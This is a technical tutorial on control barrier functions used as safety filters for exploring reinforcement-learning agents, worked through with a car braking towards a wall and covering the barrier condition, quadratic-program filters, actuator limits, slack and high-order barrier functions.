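# Control barrier functions as safety filters for exploring reinforcement-learning agents

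## Why exploration needs a safety filter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and observing how well they turn out. Engineers use it to find controllers for robots, vehicles and other machines when a good rule is hard to write by hand. On physical equipment, some of the actions the agent tries break things. A tool from control theory, the control barrier function (CBF), addresses this problem. It is a scalar function of the machine's state that a computer can use to work out, many times a second, which actions keep the machine inside a chosen set of safe states. A safety filter that uses a CBF sits between the agent and the machine, lets permitted actions through and replaces any other action with the nearest permitted one.

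At each time step the agent observes the state, a list of numbers describing the system at that moment, and picks an action using a rule called its policy. The system moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward in the long run. In the usual formalism, the Markov decision process, long-run reward is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. An agent that always repeated the best action found so far would never discover a better one, so during training it explores by deliberately varying its actions. The policy usually does this by drawing actions at random from a probability distribution, which learning gradually shifts.

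In a simple example, a car drives straight towards a wall. Its state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The action is the acceleration u, which is negative when the car brakes, and the brakes can decelerate the car by at most 5 m/s². The task might be to stop close to the wall in as little time as possible, with every attempt starting 60 m away at 20 m/s. An untrained policy produces random accelerations that roughly cancel out, so the car hits the wall after about three seconds, and the reward includes no penalty until then. But the crash became unavoidable about two seconds earlier, because the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s and it passed the 40 m mark after about one second. The agent has to crash often enough to connect the penalty with earlier states that carried none.

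In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) argue that an agent without a model of the system can learn what is unsafe only by interacting with it, so it may violate the safety requirement in its early attempts. They say this is why most successes of reinforcement learning in controlling physical systems have been in simulation, where an agent can fail many times before it succeeds.

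### Penalties, budgets and hard limits

Researchers define a "safe" agent differently, and whether it needs a filter depends on the definition. The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for approaching a wall quickly and 5 for approaching it slowly, and loses 100 for crashing. If one in fifty fast approaches ends in a crash, the fast approach still averages 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 points, so an agent that maximises reward will choose it. A penalty of 1,000 makes the slow approach score higher, but the agent still has to crash to learn how often the fast approach fails.

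A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that goes back to work by Altman in the 1990s, replaces the penalty in the reward with a separate cost at each step. The cost can simply indicate whether the system is in an unsafe state, as *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, or it can vary with the distance to the limit. The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a threshold, and *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) defines every policy below the threshold as safe. If each crash has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.01, a car that crashes in fewer than one approach in a hundred therefore counts as safe. Discounting can loosen the constraint further. If γ is 0.99 and a crash ends the attempt, a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the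 total, so a policy that always crashes at that step would meet the threshold.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to expected-cost budgets because they permit rare catastrophes on individual runs of the system. They instead require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero, which they treat as the limiting case of a CMDP with a budget of zero. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) express a similar demand as a cap on the cost of every transition. I would not call budgets a mistake, though.

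 Budgets suit harm that accumulates, such as wear or energy use. A collision is different, because a single one can end the experiment.

Zhao and colleagues also classify methods by when they satisfy the limit. Many methods produce a policy that respects the limit once training has converged, but the policies before then may violate it. Safety during training requires every intermediate policy to respect the limit, including the poor early ones. Methods that achieve this by confining the policy to a permitted subset, typically with CBFs, need substantial prior knowledge of the environment and explore less of the state space.

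### States that are already lost

To rule out failure at every step, the designer must first define failure. The constraint set contains all states that are not themselves failures, which for the car are the states with d ≥ 0. The goal is to stay in this set, but a filter that checked only whether the car had already hit the wall would act too late. At 30 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car is still in the constraint set, but full braking only slows it to 10 m/s at impact (20² − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100 = 10²).

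The filter needs a set in which the car can remain. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls a set control-invariant if, from every state in it, some available course of action keeps the system in the set for all future time. The car's constraint set is not control-invariant, because the car cannot stop in time from the state at 30 m and 20 m/s. The smaller set where d ≥ v²/10 is control-invariant, because v²/10 is the distance the car needs to stop when braking at 5 m/s². During full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, and once the car has stopped, zero acceleration keeps it there. This smaller set can therefore serve as the safe set, written in the notation of control barrier functions as h(x) ≥ 0, with h(x) = d − v²/10.

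A set is forward-invariant under a particular controller if no trajectory that starts in the set ever leaves it. The car's safe set is forward-invariant under a controller that always brakes fully until the car stops, but not under a policy that accelerates at random. Control invariance ensures that an acceptable action always exists, so a filter that lets only acceptable actions through makes the set forward-invariant whatever the policy outputs.

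The gap between the two sets also matters on real machines. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a rebuilt Segway, a two-wheeled robot that had to keep its body within 15 degrees of upright. A filter based on the angle alone would have ignored the limits on motor voltage, forward speed and rate of rotation, so the engineers computed a safe set that accounted for all of them. When commanded to swing beyond 15 degrees, the robot stayed within the limit only when the filter was active. With the filter, it also withstood a kick that toppled it when unfiltered. The filter's calculation took 0.4 milliseconds on average on a small onboard computer. The robot's controller was a conventional one that did no learning, so the experiment does not show how an agent would learn with the filter in place.

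### One filtered step

At each step, an exploring agent receives the current state from its sensors. The policy samples a proposed action, and the filter checks whether that action would keep the system in the safe set. If it would, the action passes unchanged; otherwise the filter corrects it. The system then moves under the executed action, and the agent records the state, the action, the reward and the new state for its next policy update. Designers must choose whether to record the proposed or the executed action, and the choice matters because the two can differ widely.

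Suppose the car is 41 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and a simple filter checks the state 0.1 s ahead. The policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². After that step the car would be 39.0 m from the wall at 20.2 m/s and would need 40.8 m to stop, so the filter rejects the action. Coasting also fails, because the car would have 39.0 m and need 40.0 m. The filter therefore applies the mildest braking that passes, about 2.5 m/s². A CBF replaces the look-ahead with a limit on how fast the margin h may shrink, in its simplest form dh/dt ≥ −αh for a chosen constant α.

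Some safety filters make larger corrections than necessary. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes action replacement, in which a separate safe policy takes over, from action projection, which changes the proposed action to a permitted one. A replacement filter might have braked the car at the full 5 m/s². Wang and colleagues note that switching to a fallback only at the edge of the safe set is in principle least restrictive. But it can make the machine chatter, changing commands rapidly and erratically, when the controller keeps pushing towards the edge. A CBF filter intervenes earlier and more smoothly.

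### What the designer must supply

The check on the car used a dynamics model, a safe set and a measurement of the state. The dynamics model predicts how the state changes under an action, here with the equations dd/dt = −v and dv/dt = u. Most work on CBFs assumes the control-affine form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action enters linearly. The car fits this form with x = (d, v), f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1). The model can be imperfect at first. Cheng and colleagues allow one that ignores friction, provided that the agent learns the error from data and the filter keeps a margin for the remaining uncertainty.

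The safe set is usually harder to provide than the measurement. For the car, it follows from a school physics formula, but there is no such formula for a walking robot or an aircraft. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a CBF is easy to use once it is available, and that the main challenge is finding a function whose safe set is control-invariant when the actions have limits. For the measurement, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for fresh state estimates with justified bounds on their uncertainty. It also calls for corrective actions that the machine can carry out and a fallback for when the filter's optimisation fails.

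The filter's calculation uses neither the reward nor a trained policy, so an engineer can give the car a new task without changing the filter. The filter's output would also be the same whether the proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² came from an untrained network or a human driver. Oh and colleagues formalize this independence in a theorem. If the filter is perfect and every training run starts inside the safe set, the filtered system never leaves that set, for any sequence of policies from any learning algorithm. They call a filter perfect if it always returns a safe action and never alters an action that is already safe. The theorem follows almost directly from this definition, so in practice safety depends on how close a filter built with a real model, safe set and sensor can come to being perfect.

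### Origins

The mathematics is decades older than its use in machine learning. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo published necessary and sufficient conditions for the solutions of a differential equation to remain in a given set; Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the German original in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. The modern form of the condition applies only at the edge of the set, where the motion must point inwards or along the edge, so that dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. According to Ames and Coogan's overview, Bony and Brezis independently rediscovered the result around 1970. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates, functions that prove that a system whose controller is already fixed cannot reach an unsafe state. Wieland and Allgöwer extended the idea to systems with a free choice of action in 2007 and gave the first definition of a control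 barrier function, but they required an action under which h does not fall at all, so the car would have to brake fully even 500 m from the wall. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada presented a less restrictive version in 2014 for adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed while keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed it into the form now in general use, which lets h fall while it is large and slows the fall as h approaches zero. In 2019 Cheng and colleagues combined such a filter with model-free reinforcement learning, whose algorithms learn a policy without a dynamics model of their own. They claim to be the first to do so, while acknowledging earlier work that protected model-free learners with backup controllers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists their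 method alongside successors from 2025 and 2026 that apply CBF filters to learned policies during training or deployment.

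## The barrier condition and the filter that enforces it

A filter that checks the state one step ahead has to simulate each candidate action before it can accept or reject it. The barrier condition reduces this check to one inequality on the action. It starts from the control-affine dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the motion of the system when the action is zero and g(x) converts the action u into a change in that motion. The safe set contains the states with h(x) ≥ 0. As the state moves, the chain rule gives the rate at which h changes:

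dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

The gradient ∇h(x) gives the rate at which h changes with each state variable. Papers on CBFs usually abbreviate the two terms as L_f h(x) and L_g h(x)u, using Lie derivative notation. L_f h(x) is the part of h's rate of change that the agent cannot influence at that instant. L_g h(x) has one entry for each component of the action, which measures how strongly that component raises or lowers h.

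A continuously differentiable function h is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has an available action u that satisfies the barrier condition:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

An action is available if the motors or brakes can deliver it. The rate α is a positive constant, measured in 1/s when time is in seconds. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues generalize the definition by replacing αh with α(h), where α can be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. They also impose the condition on a region that can extend beyond the safe set.

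For the car, h = d − v²/10 is the distance in metres that would remain after an emergency stop. Its gradient is (1, −v/5). With f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1), this gives L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/5, so dh/dt = −v − vu/5. While the car moves towards the wall, the barrier condition therefore becomes

u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1).

At 14 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the car needs 10 m to stop, so h = 4. With α = 1, the largest permitted acceleration is 5(0.4 − 1) = −3 m/s². If the policy outputs +2 m/s², h would fall at 14 m/s, but the condition allows at most 4 m/s. The filter replaces +2 m/s² with −3 m/s², so h falls at exactly 4 m/s.

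Full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe set, because u = −5 makes dh/dt zero, so h is a CBF for every positive α. In 2016, Ames and colleagues used the same kind of braking term to keep a simulated car within 0.9 m of the centre of its lane. They replaced v with sideways speed and limited sideways acceleration to 0.3 g.

The distance d would not work as a CBF. Its derivative is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so no action could satisfy the condition at 14 m and 20 m/s, where it becomes −20 ≥ −14. The distance has relative degree two, meaning that the action first appears in its second derivative. An extension called the exponential CBF puts the condition on that second derivative. For the car, one version of it requires u ≤ d − 2v, which at 14 m and 10 m/s means braking at at least 6 m/s². The car cannot brake that hard, although it could still stop in time.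 Finding a function that respects such limits is a separate problem.

### Why the condition keeps the system safe

Suppose the executed action satisfies the barrier condition at every moment. Then h, as a function of time, satisfies dh/dt + αh ≥ 0. Multiplying by e^(αt), which is always positive, and applying the product rule gives

d/dt [e^(αt)h(t)] = e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0.

The quantity e^(αt)h(t) therefore never decreases. It starts at h(0), so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) at every later time. If the system starts in the safe set, this bound is never negative, so the system stays in the set. With h(0) = 4 m and α = 1, the car keeps a margin of at least 1.47 m after one second and 0.20 m after three. The margin can approach zero but never reaches it in finite time.

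The proof relies on h never falling below the solution of dy/dt = −αy that starts from the same value. The comparison lemma, a standard result, extends the proof to the general form with α(h).

The inequality also applies to a system that starts outside the safe set, if the condition can still hold there. From h(0) = −1, it gives h(t) ≥ −e^(−αt), so the system returns towards the set. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues note that this helps in practice because noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of the set. The car cannot recover this way. At 9 m and 10 m/s, h is −1 and the condition with α = 1 requires −5.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver.

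The proof requires h to be continuously differentiable, so that the chain rule applies. It also requires the controller to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state changes the action by at most a fixed multiple of that change. If f and g are Lipschitz continuous too, the differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting state, at least for some time, and the guarantee holds only as long as that solution exists.

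The gradient of h must also not vanish on the edge of the safe set. This matters when a system starts exactly on the edge, because the argument for that case relies on Nagumo's theorem. For example, if h = x³ and dx/dt = −1, then dh/dt is zero at x = 0, which seems acceptable, but the state immediately leaves the set. The 2019 overview notes that the 2016 paper's proof needed this requirement but did not state it.

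Ames and colleagues also prove a converse. If the safe set is closed and bounded, the gradient of h does not vanish on its edge, and some controller keeps the system inside, then h satisfies the barrier condition for some function α(h). Among sets that meet these requirements on shape and gradient, the condition therefore excludes none that a controller could keep the system inside. The converse can fail for unbounded sets. In a counterexample from the 2016 paper, h rises at a rate of 1 everywhere on the edge of an unbounded set, but at any fixed distance inside there are points where h falls arbitrarily fast, so no α(h) satisfies the condition.

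An exploring policy breaks the Lipschitz assumption because it draws a new random action at each step, even from the same state. The proof can be repaired by running the filter continuously and keeping the proposed action fixed during each step. Within a step, the filtered action is then an ordinary function of the state, so the inequality holds throughout the step, and chaining the steps gives the same bound over the whole run. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, suggest this arrangement for slow policies, with the policy's action held fixed and the filter recomputed at a higher rate. Most implementations hold the executed action instead, so they check the condition only at the start of each step, which weakens the guarantee.

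The word "barrier" comes from an older form of the method, which used a function such as B = 1/h that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. This form gives the same kind of guarantee, but B is undefined outside the set and huge near its edge. When Ames and colleagues compared the two forms in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, h produced a smoother control signal, though they described their experience as limited.

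### What the rate α changes

The rate α changes how the system may move inside the safe set, but not the set itself. The table shows the effect on the car when the policy proposes an acceleration of +2 m/s² at a distance of 14 m and a speed of 10 m/s. The last column gives the distance, 10 + 10/α metres, at which a car moving at a steady 10 m/s must begin to brake.

| α (1/s) | Largest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Executed action (m/s²) | Braking must begin at |
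|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | −4 | 30 m |
| 1 | −3 | −3 | 20 m |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 15 m |
| 5 | +5 | +2 | 12 m |

A small α makes the car brake early and gradually. Suppose the car coasts at 10 m/s until it meets the limit. With α = 0.5, it is braking at only about 1 m/s² half a second later. With α = 5, it keeps its speed until it is 2 m from the last point at which it could stop, and half a second later it is braking at about 4.5 m/s². The larger α gets the car to its destination sooner, but it makes the ride rougher and leaves less margin for a late measurement or a weak brake. A small α also makes the filter override more of a learning agent's proposals in states from which the car could still stop easily.

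At α = 0, the condition reduces to Wieland and Allgöwer's. As α grows without limit, the condition restricts actions only at the boundary of the safe set, as in Nagumo's theorem, and the filter approaches one that does nothing until the last moment.

Some functions h do not work with every α. In a state where L_g h = 0, the action has no immediate effect on h, so the condition holds only if L_f h ≥ −αh. If h is falling there, a small α can make the condition impossible to satisfy. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an example without this problem. Its system has the same basic dynamics as the car, with unlimited acceleration as the action, and must stay outside an ellipse in the plane of position and velocity. At every state where the acceleration has no immediate effect on h, h is rising, so any positive α works. In a simulation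 with α = 1, the filtered system stayed outside the ellipse for all eight seconds from each of six starting states, while an unfiltered run entered it.

### The filter as a quadratic program

Finding the permitted action nearest to the proposed action u_prop is an optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −αh(x).

At a given state, everything in the constraint except u is fixed, so the constraint is linear in u. The objective is quadratic, so the problem is a quadratic program (QP). Let a be the vector L_g h(x) and let b be −L_f h(x) − αh(x). The constraint becomes a·u ≥ b, and the permitted actions fill the space on one side of a flat boundary.

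If the proposal already satisfies a·u_prop ≥ b, it is its own nearest permitted action. Otherwise the solution lies on the boundary. To find it, introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ and set the derivative of ½‖u − u_prop‖² − λ(a·u − b) to zero. This gives u = u_prop + λa, so the correction is perpendicular to the boundary. Substituting into a·u = b gives λ = (b − a·u_prop)/‖a‖². A single formula covers both cases:

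u = u_prop + max(0, b − a·u_prop) a/‖a‖²

At 14 m and 10 m/s with α = 1, the car has a = −2 and b = 6. The proposed action of +2 gives a·u_prop = −4, which is 10 less than b. The multiplier is this shortfall divided by a², or 10/4 = 2.5, and the executed action is 2 + 2.5 × (−2) = −3, as before.

When an action has more than one component, the projection changes the proposed action as little as possible. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used the formula to train a simulated robot that chooses its velocity on a plane and must avoid obstacles. There, h is the clearance to the nearest obstacle, and the gradient of h points directly away from that obstacle. Suppose the clearance is 0.5 m, α is 1 and the policy proposes moving at 2 m/s towards the obstacle and 1 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Because the formula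 needs no numerical solver, Yang and colleagues could apply it with little computation in 4,096 simulated environments at once.

Which safe action is "nearest" depends on the units. If a vehicle has one action in m/s² and another in radians of steering angle, the designer must decide how large a steering change is equivalent to 1 m/s² of braking. This decision sets the weight on each component in the QP, and components with low weights take more of the correction.

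The formula also shows when the filter satisfies the Lipschitz assumption of the proof. The maximum causes no jump, but dividing by ‖a‖² can violate the assumption where the action loses its influence on h. Ames and colleagues (2016) proved that a closely related QP has a Lipschitz solution inside the safe set if its functions are Lipschitz and the action always influences the barrier function. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives similar conditions. The car's action does not influence h at v = 0, where L_g h vanishes. This is harmless at a positive distance from the wall, because the limit on u grows very large as v approaches zero and the filter stops intervening. Only the point at d = 0 and v = 0 remains a problem, and by the exponential bound a car that starts with h > 0 never reaches it.

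### Limits on the actions

The basic formula ignores the limits of the brakes and motors. In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) treat the case of one barrier condition and separate lower and upper limits on each action component. They first test whether any action within these limits satisfies the condition. Setting each component to the limit that raises h most gives the largest possible value of a·u, and the QP has a solution exactly when that value is at least b. For the car, full braking gives the largest value, a·u = v. Since b = v − αh, the test reduces to αh ≥ 0, so the filter always has a solution inside the safe set.

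If a solution exists, the filter can find it by shifting every component of the proposal along the direction of correction, clipping each at its limits, and increasing the shift until the barrier condition holds. Suppose the car has two separate actions, an engine that adds between 0 and 3 m/s² and a brake that subtracts between 0 and 5. The policy proposes +2 from the engine and nothing from the brake, and the total must not exceed −3. Ignoring the limits, the nearest solution splits the correction of 5 equally and sets the engine to −0.5 and the brake to −2.5. Clipping the engine at its lower limit of 0 would leave a total of −2.5, which violates the condition. The brake must supply the remaining 0.5, so the solution is 0 for the engine and −3 for the brake.

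Autenrieb and colleagues show that if the proposal is within the limits, this redistribution takes at most as many passes as there are action components. A general QP solver instead stops when its error falls below a tolerance. An engineer may then be unable to tell whether a failed calculation means that no safe action exists or that the solver did not converge, and only the second problem calls for better software.

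A policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution will sometimes propose actions outside the limits, and the designer might clip them before filtering. Autenrieb and colleagues warn that clipping first can change the filter's output when the action has several components. Suppose the policy proposes +9 from the engine. The exact QP stays as close as possible to 9, so it runs the engine at +2 against a fully applied brake. If the designer first clips the proposal to the engine's maximum of 3, the filter switches the engine off and brakes at 3 m/s². Both results satisfy the condition, but clipping first gives plainly better driving, and there is little value in staying close to an action the car can't perform.

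Limits on the action also affect whether h is a CBF. In their simulation of adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues began with a function that kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front but ignored limits on force. The car kept its distance, but its accelerations exceeded the comfort limit of a quarter of g. They then derived a function that included the force limits, and the car braked earlier and met both requirements. They could not prove that the filter remains Lipschitz when the QP contains limits on the action.

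A limit on how quickly the brakes can respond causes a similar problem. If the car is coasting and its acceleration can change by only 2 m/s² per step, it cannot reach −3 m/s² in the next step, even though that is well within the brakes' range. The function d − v²/10 relies on instant braking, so it is no longer a CBF for this car. The feasibility test would detect the failure only at the step in which it occurs. As Autenrieb and colleagues stress, a solution at the current step does not guarantee one at later steps.

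### Conflicting constraints and slack

Most machines have more than one thing to avoid. The designer can write a separate function h for each and add its barrier condition to the QP. Each condition rules out part of the action space, and the filter chooses the nearest action that remains. With several conditions, the QP generally no longer has a simple one-line solution, but a solver can handle it quickly.

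Conditions can conflict, leaving the filter no action that satisfies them all. Suppose a lorry is following the car closely, and a condition that keeps the two apart requires u ≥ −2, while the wall requires u ≤ −3. No action satisfies both. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) gives a general test for such conflicts. Each condition has the form c + d·u ≥ 0, where c is a number and d now stands for a vector of coefficients. The conditions conflict exactly when their left-hand sides can be multiplied by non-negative weights and added so that the terms in u cancel and the sum is negative. Here the conditions are −3 − u ≥ 0 and 2 + u ≥ 0, and adding their left-hand sides gives −1.

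Raising α for the wall to 2 would change its requirement to u ≤ −1 and remove the conflict for the moment. But the margin to the wall would then shrink faster, and the requirement would tighten towards u ≤ −5 as the margin disappears. Unless the lorry drops back first, the conflict would return. This can happen because each safe set may be control-invariant by itself while their intersection is not. The designer would have to find one set that accounts for both the wall and the lorry.

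In some systems the conflict cannot occur. Cohen and colleagues consider a system with as many controlled quantities as action components, where each quantity must stay between a lower and an upper bound. If the actions can steer all the quantities independently, the barrier conditions are always compatible, because the conditions on different quantities can be met separately and the two bounds on a single quantity leave room between them. The filter is also Lipschitz and has a closed form. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated the result on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The result does not cover limits on the actions, which is a serious restriction because a motor at its limit can no longer steer two quantities independently.

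When the designer cannot rule out a conflict, the usual remedy is slack. The filter may violate the barrier condition by an amount ε, at a price:

minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² + ½pε², subject to a·u ≥ b − ε.

The limits on the action stay strict because they are physical, like the maximum force of a brake, and a penalty can't change them. Emam and colleagues use a filter of this kind around a randomly exploring policy, with one slack variable shared by all the barrier conditions. They include the slack so that the calculation still returns an action in states where no action satisfies the conditions and a violation is inevitable.

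The price of this is the guarantee. If ε never exceeds some value E, the same integration as before gives only

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) − (E/α)(1 − e^(−αt)).

With α = 1 and E = 1 m/s, the car could end up as much as 1 m short of the room it needs to stop. In the conflict with the lorry, a heavily penalised slack that loosens both limits on u equally would make the car brake at about 2.5 m/s². The margin to the wall would then fall at 5 m/s instead of the permitted 4. If each condition has its own slack, the penalty weights determine which condition is relaxed more, so a designer who sets them is choosing which collision to risk, even if the code doesn't make this explicit. With a weight 100 times larger on the wall, the car brakes at almost 3 m/s², and nearly all of the risk is of a collision with the lorry.

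A quadratic penalty also loosens the safety constraint when there is no conflict. With only the wall to consider and a penalty weight of p = 1, the optimal solution at 14 m is to brake at 2 m/s² instead of the required 3, although the brakes could easily do more. With p = 1,000, the optimal braking is 2.999 m/s², so the weight has to be large. A stricter design first solves the QP without slack and adds slack only if no solution exists.

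Ames and colleagues instead give slack only to the goal. Their QP contains a barrier condition and a separate condition that drives the system towards a goal, such as a chosen cruising speed. In the cruise-control simulation, the car aimed for 22 m/s but settled at the speed of the slower vehicle ahead to keep its distance. This use of slack does not weaken the safety guarantee, but it does not help when two safety conditions conflict. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* explains that a filter built from a backup policy always has a solution while the system is in the safe set, even under actuator limits, because the backup action satisfies the filter's conditions. For the car, the backup action is full braking.

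### One exploratory step

Suppose a partly trained policy controls the car at 14 m and 10 m/s, with α = 1. It draws its action from a normal distribution with a mean of −2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 2 m/s², and this time it draws +0.6 m/s². That action would make h fall at 11.2 m/s, so the filter executes −3 m/s² instead. After 0.1 s the car is about 13.0 m from the wall at 9.7 m/s, and h has dropped from 4 to 3.61 m. The limit for the policy's next draw is −3.14 m/s².

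The car would have ended up in the same place if the policy had drawn −2.9 or +2, because the filter changes every proposal above −3 to −3. About 69% of the policy's distribution lies in that range. Another 24% lies between −5 and −3 and passes unchanged. The remaining 7% lies below −5, which is full braking, so the car executes those proposals as −5. This turns the policy's smooth bell curve into a tall spike at −3, a small one at −5 and a thin spread between them. The mean executed action is −3.3 instead of −2, and the standard deviation is about 0.6 instead of 2.

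The rate α controls the size of the main spike. With α = 0.5, the limit is −4 and the filter changes 84% of the proposals. With α = 2, it changes 31%, and with α = 5, almost none. A cautious (low) α therefore makes the agent's experience less varied well before the car is in danger.

How much this loss of variety matters depends on what the agent needs to discover. The agent loses nothing by not trying actions that would carry the car out of the safe set. But because −2.9 and +2 produce the same next state, it cannot learn from experience how they differ. The loss is smaller when the action has several components. For the robot among obstacles, the filter moves proposals onto a line rather than a single point, so the robot still tries many sideways velocities while the filter limits its approach. Yang and colleagues still argue that for complicated machines such as humanoid robots, filtering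 can restrict exploration too much and prevent the agent from finding new or efficient movements. In their simple navigation task, training with the filter alone converged faster than training without it, so the loss of variety did no visible harm there.

Bunching can help when the task rewards a fast approach, because the best permitted action near the wall may well be the limit itself, and the filter makes the agent try it repeatedly. Bunching helps less when the agent needs to learn the benefits of gentler, earlier braking, since only 31% of its proposals at 14 m brake harder than the limit.

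Making the policy more random does not necessarily restore the variety. Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm that Emam and colleagues use, adds a reward bonus for spreading out the policy's actions. The bonus depends on the proposed actions, so a policy can receive it even when the filter maps most of them to the same value. Doubling the policy's standard deviation to 4 would make 60% of the executed actions exactly −3 and 23% exactly −5. Only 17% would take any other value, down from 24%.

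## Which states can be kept safe

A car that is 5 m from a wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s has not crashed yet, but it needs 10 m to stop. The safe set must exclude every state from which the car can't stop in time. It can also exclude some states from which the car could still stop, so some safe sets are larger than others.

One control-invariant set inside the constraint set contains all the others. The union of two control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, because the system can follow the controller that works for the set it started in. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest, and it contains every state from which some controller can avoid failure forever. For the car driving towards the wall, this is the set d ≥ v²/10, and from any state outside it the car will crash even under full braking.

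The largest set depends on possible disturbances as well as on the car's brakes. Oh and colleagues define it for systems with random outcomes, where an action is safe only if every possible next state lies in the set. If wet patches could reduce the car's braking to 4 m/s² at any moment, the set would shrink to d ≥ v²/8, and at 10 m/s the car would need 12.5 m to stop instead of 10 m.

A designer can use a smaller set out of caution or because nobody knows the largest one. Planning for braking at only 2.5 m/s², for example, gives d ≥ v²/5. This set is also control-invariant, so the car stays safe, but the agent cannot explore outside it. At 14 m from the wall, the agent never drives faster than 8.4 m/s, although the car could stop from 11.8 m/s. The task in which every attempt starts 60 m away at 20 m/s cannot begin, because the smaller set requires 80 m at that speed. Longer training does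 not recover the excluded states, and the agent's data do not show that they were safe. Oh and colleagues' proof that filtering need not reduce final performance assumes a filter built on the largest set.

### When the action does not appear in dh/dt

If h is the distance to the wall, it has relative degree two, meaning that the acceleration appears only in its second derivative. Limits on position often have this property because motors and brakes produce forces.

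Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, handle such limits with a high-order CBF, which replaces the single barrier condition with a chain of conditions. For the car, the chain starts with the ordinary barrier condition on d, with a rate α₁. It requires the quantity ψ = α₁d − v to be at least zero. The action cannot change ψ instantly, but it does appear in the derivative of ψ. The designer therefore treats ψ as a barrier function in its own right and requires dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ, which gives

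u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

The safety proof applies the earlier argument twice. If the car starts with ψ ≥ 0, the condition on u keeps ψ at or above zero. As long as ψ ≥ 0, the distance satisfies its own barrier condition, so d stays at or above zero too. The safe set contains the states where both d ≥ 0 and v ≤ α₁d. With constant rates, this construction is the exponential CBF, which Nguyen and Sreenath proposed in 2016 for limits of any relative degree. Xiao and Belta allow other increasing functions in place of the constant rates.

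With both rates equal to 1, this condition is u ≤ d − 2v. At d = 14 m and v = 10 m/s, it requires u ≤ −6 m/s², which is harder braking than the car can manage. The state is still inside the safe set, because 10 is less than 14, so d is not a valid high-order CBF for this car with these rates.

Raising α₂ postpones the problem. With α₂ = 3, the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² in this state. But if it keeps using the highest acceleration the condition allows, about 0.6 s later it is 8.4 m from the wall at 7.7 m/s, and the condition requires it to brake at 5.8 m/s², although steady braking at 3.6 m/s² would be enough to stop it.

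The extra demand comes from the shape of the set. A car that moves along the edge v = α₁d decelerates at α₁v, so it brakes hardest at high speed and more gently as it nears the wall. The quickest safe stop uses full braking throughout. For the brakes to suffice everywhere along the edge, α₁v must never exceed 5 m/s². If the car never drives faster than 10 m/s, α₁ can be at most 0.5, and the set then requires the car to be at least 20 m from the wall at that speed. A top speed of 20 m/s lowers the limit on α₁ to 0.25.

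| Speed | Stopping distance | Required with α₁ = 0.5 | Required with α₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m | 40 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | brakes too weak | 80 m |

The required distance is twice the stopping distance at top speed, and the multiple grows as speed falls. To include a start 60 m away at 20 m/s, α₁ must be at least 1/3, but the brakes' limit requires it to be at most 1/4, so no constant α₁ works.

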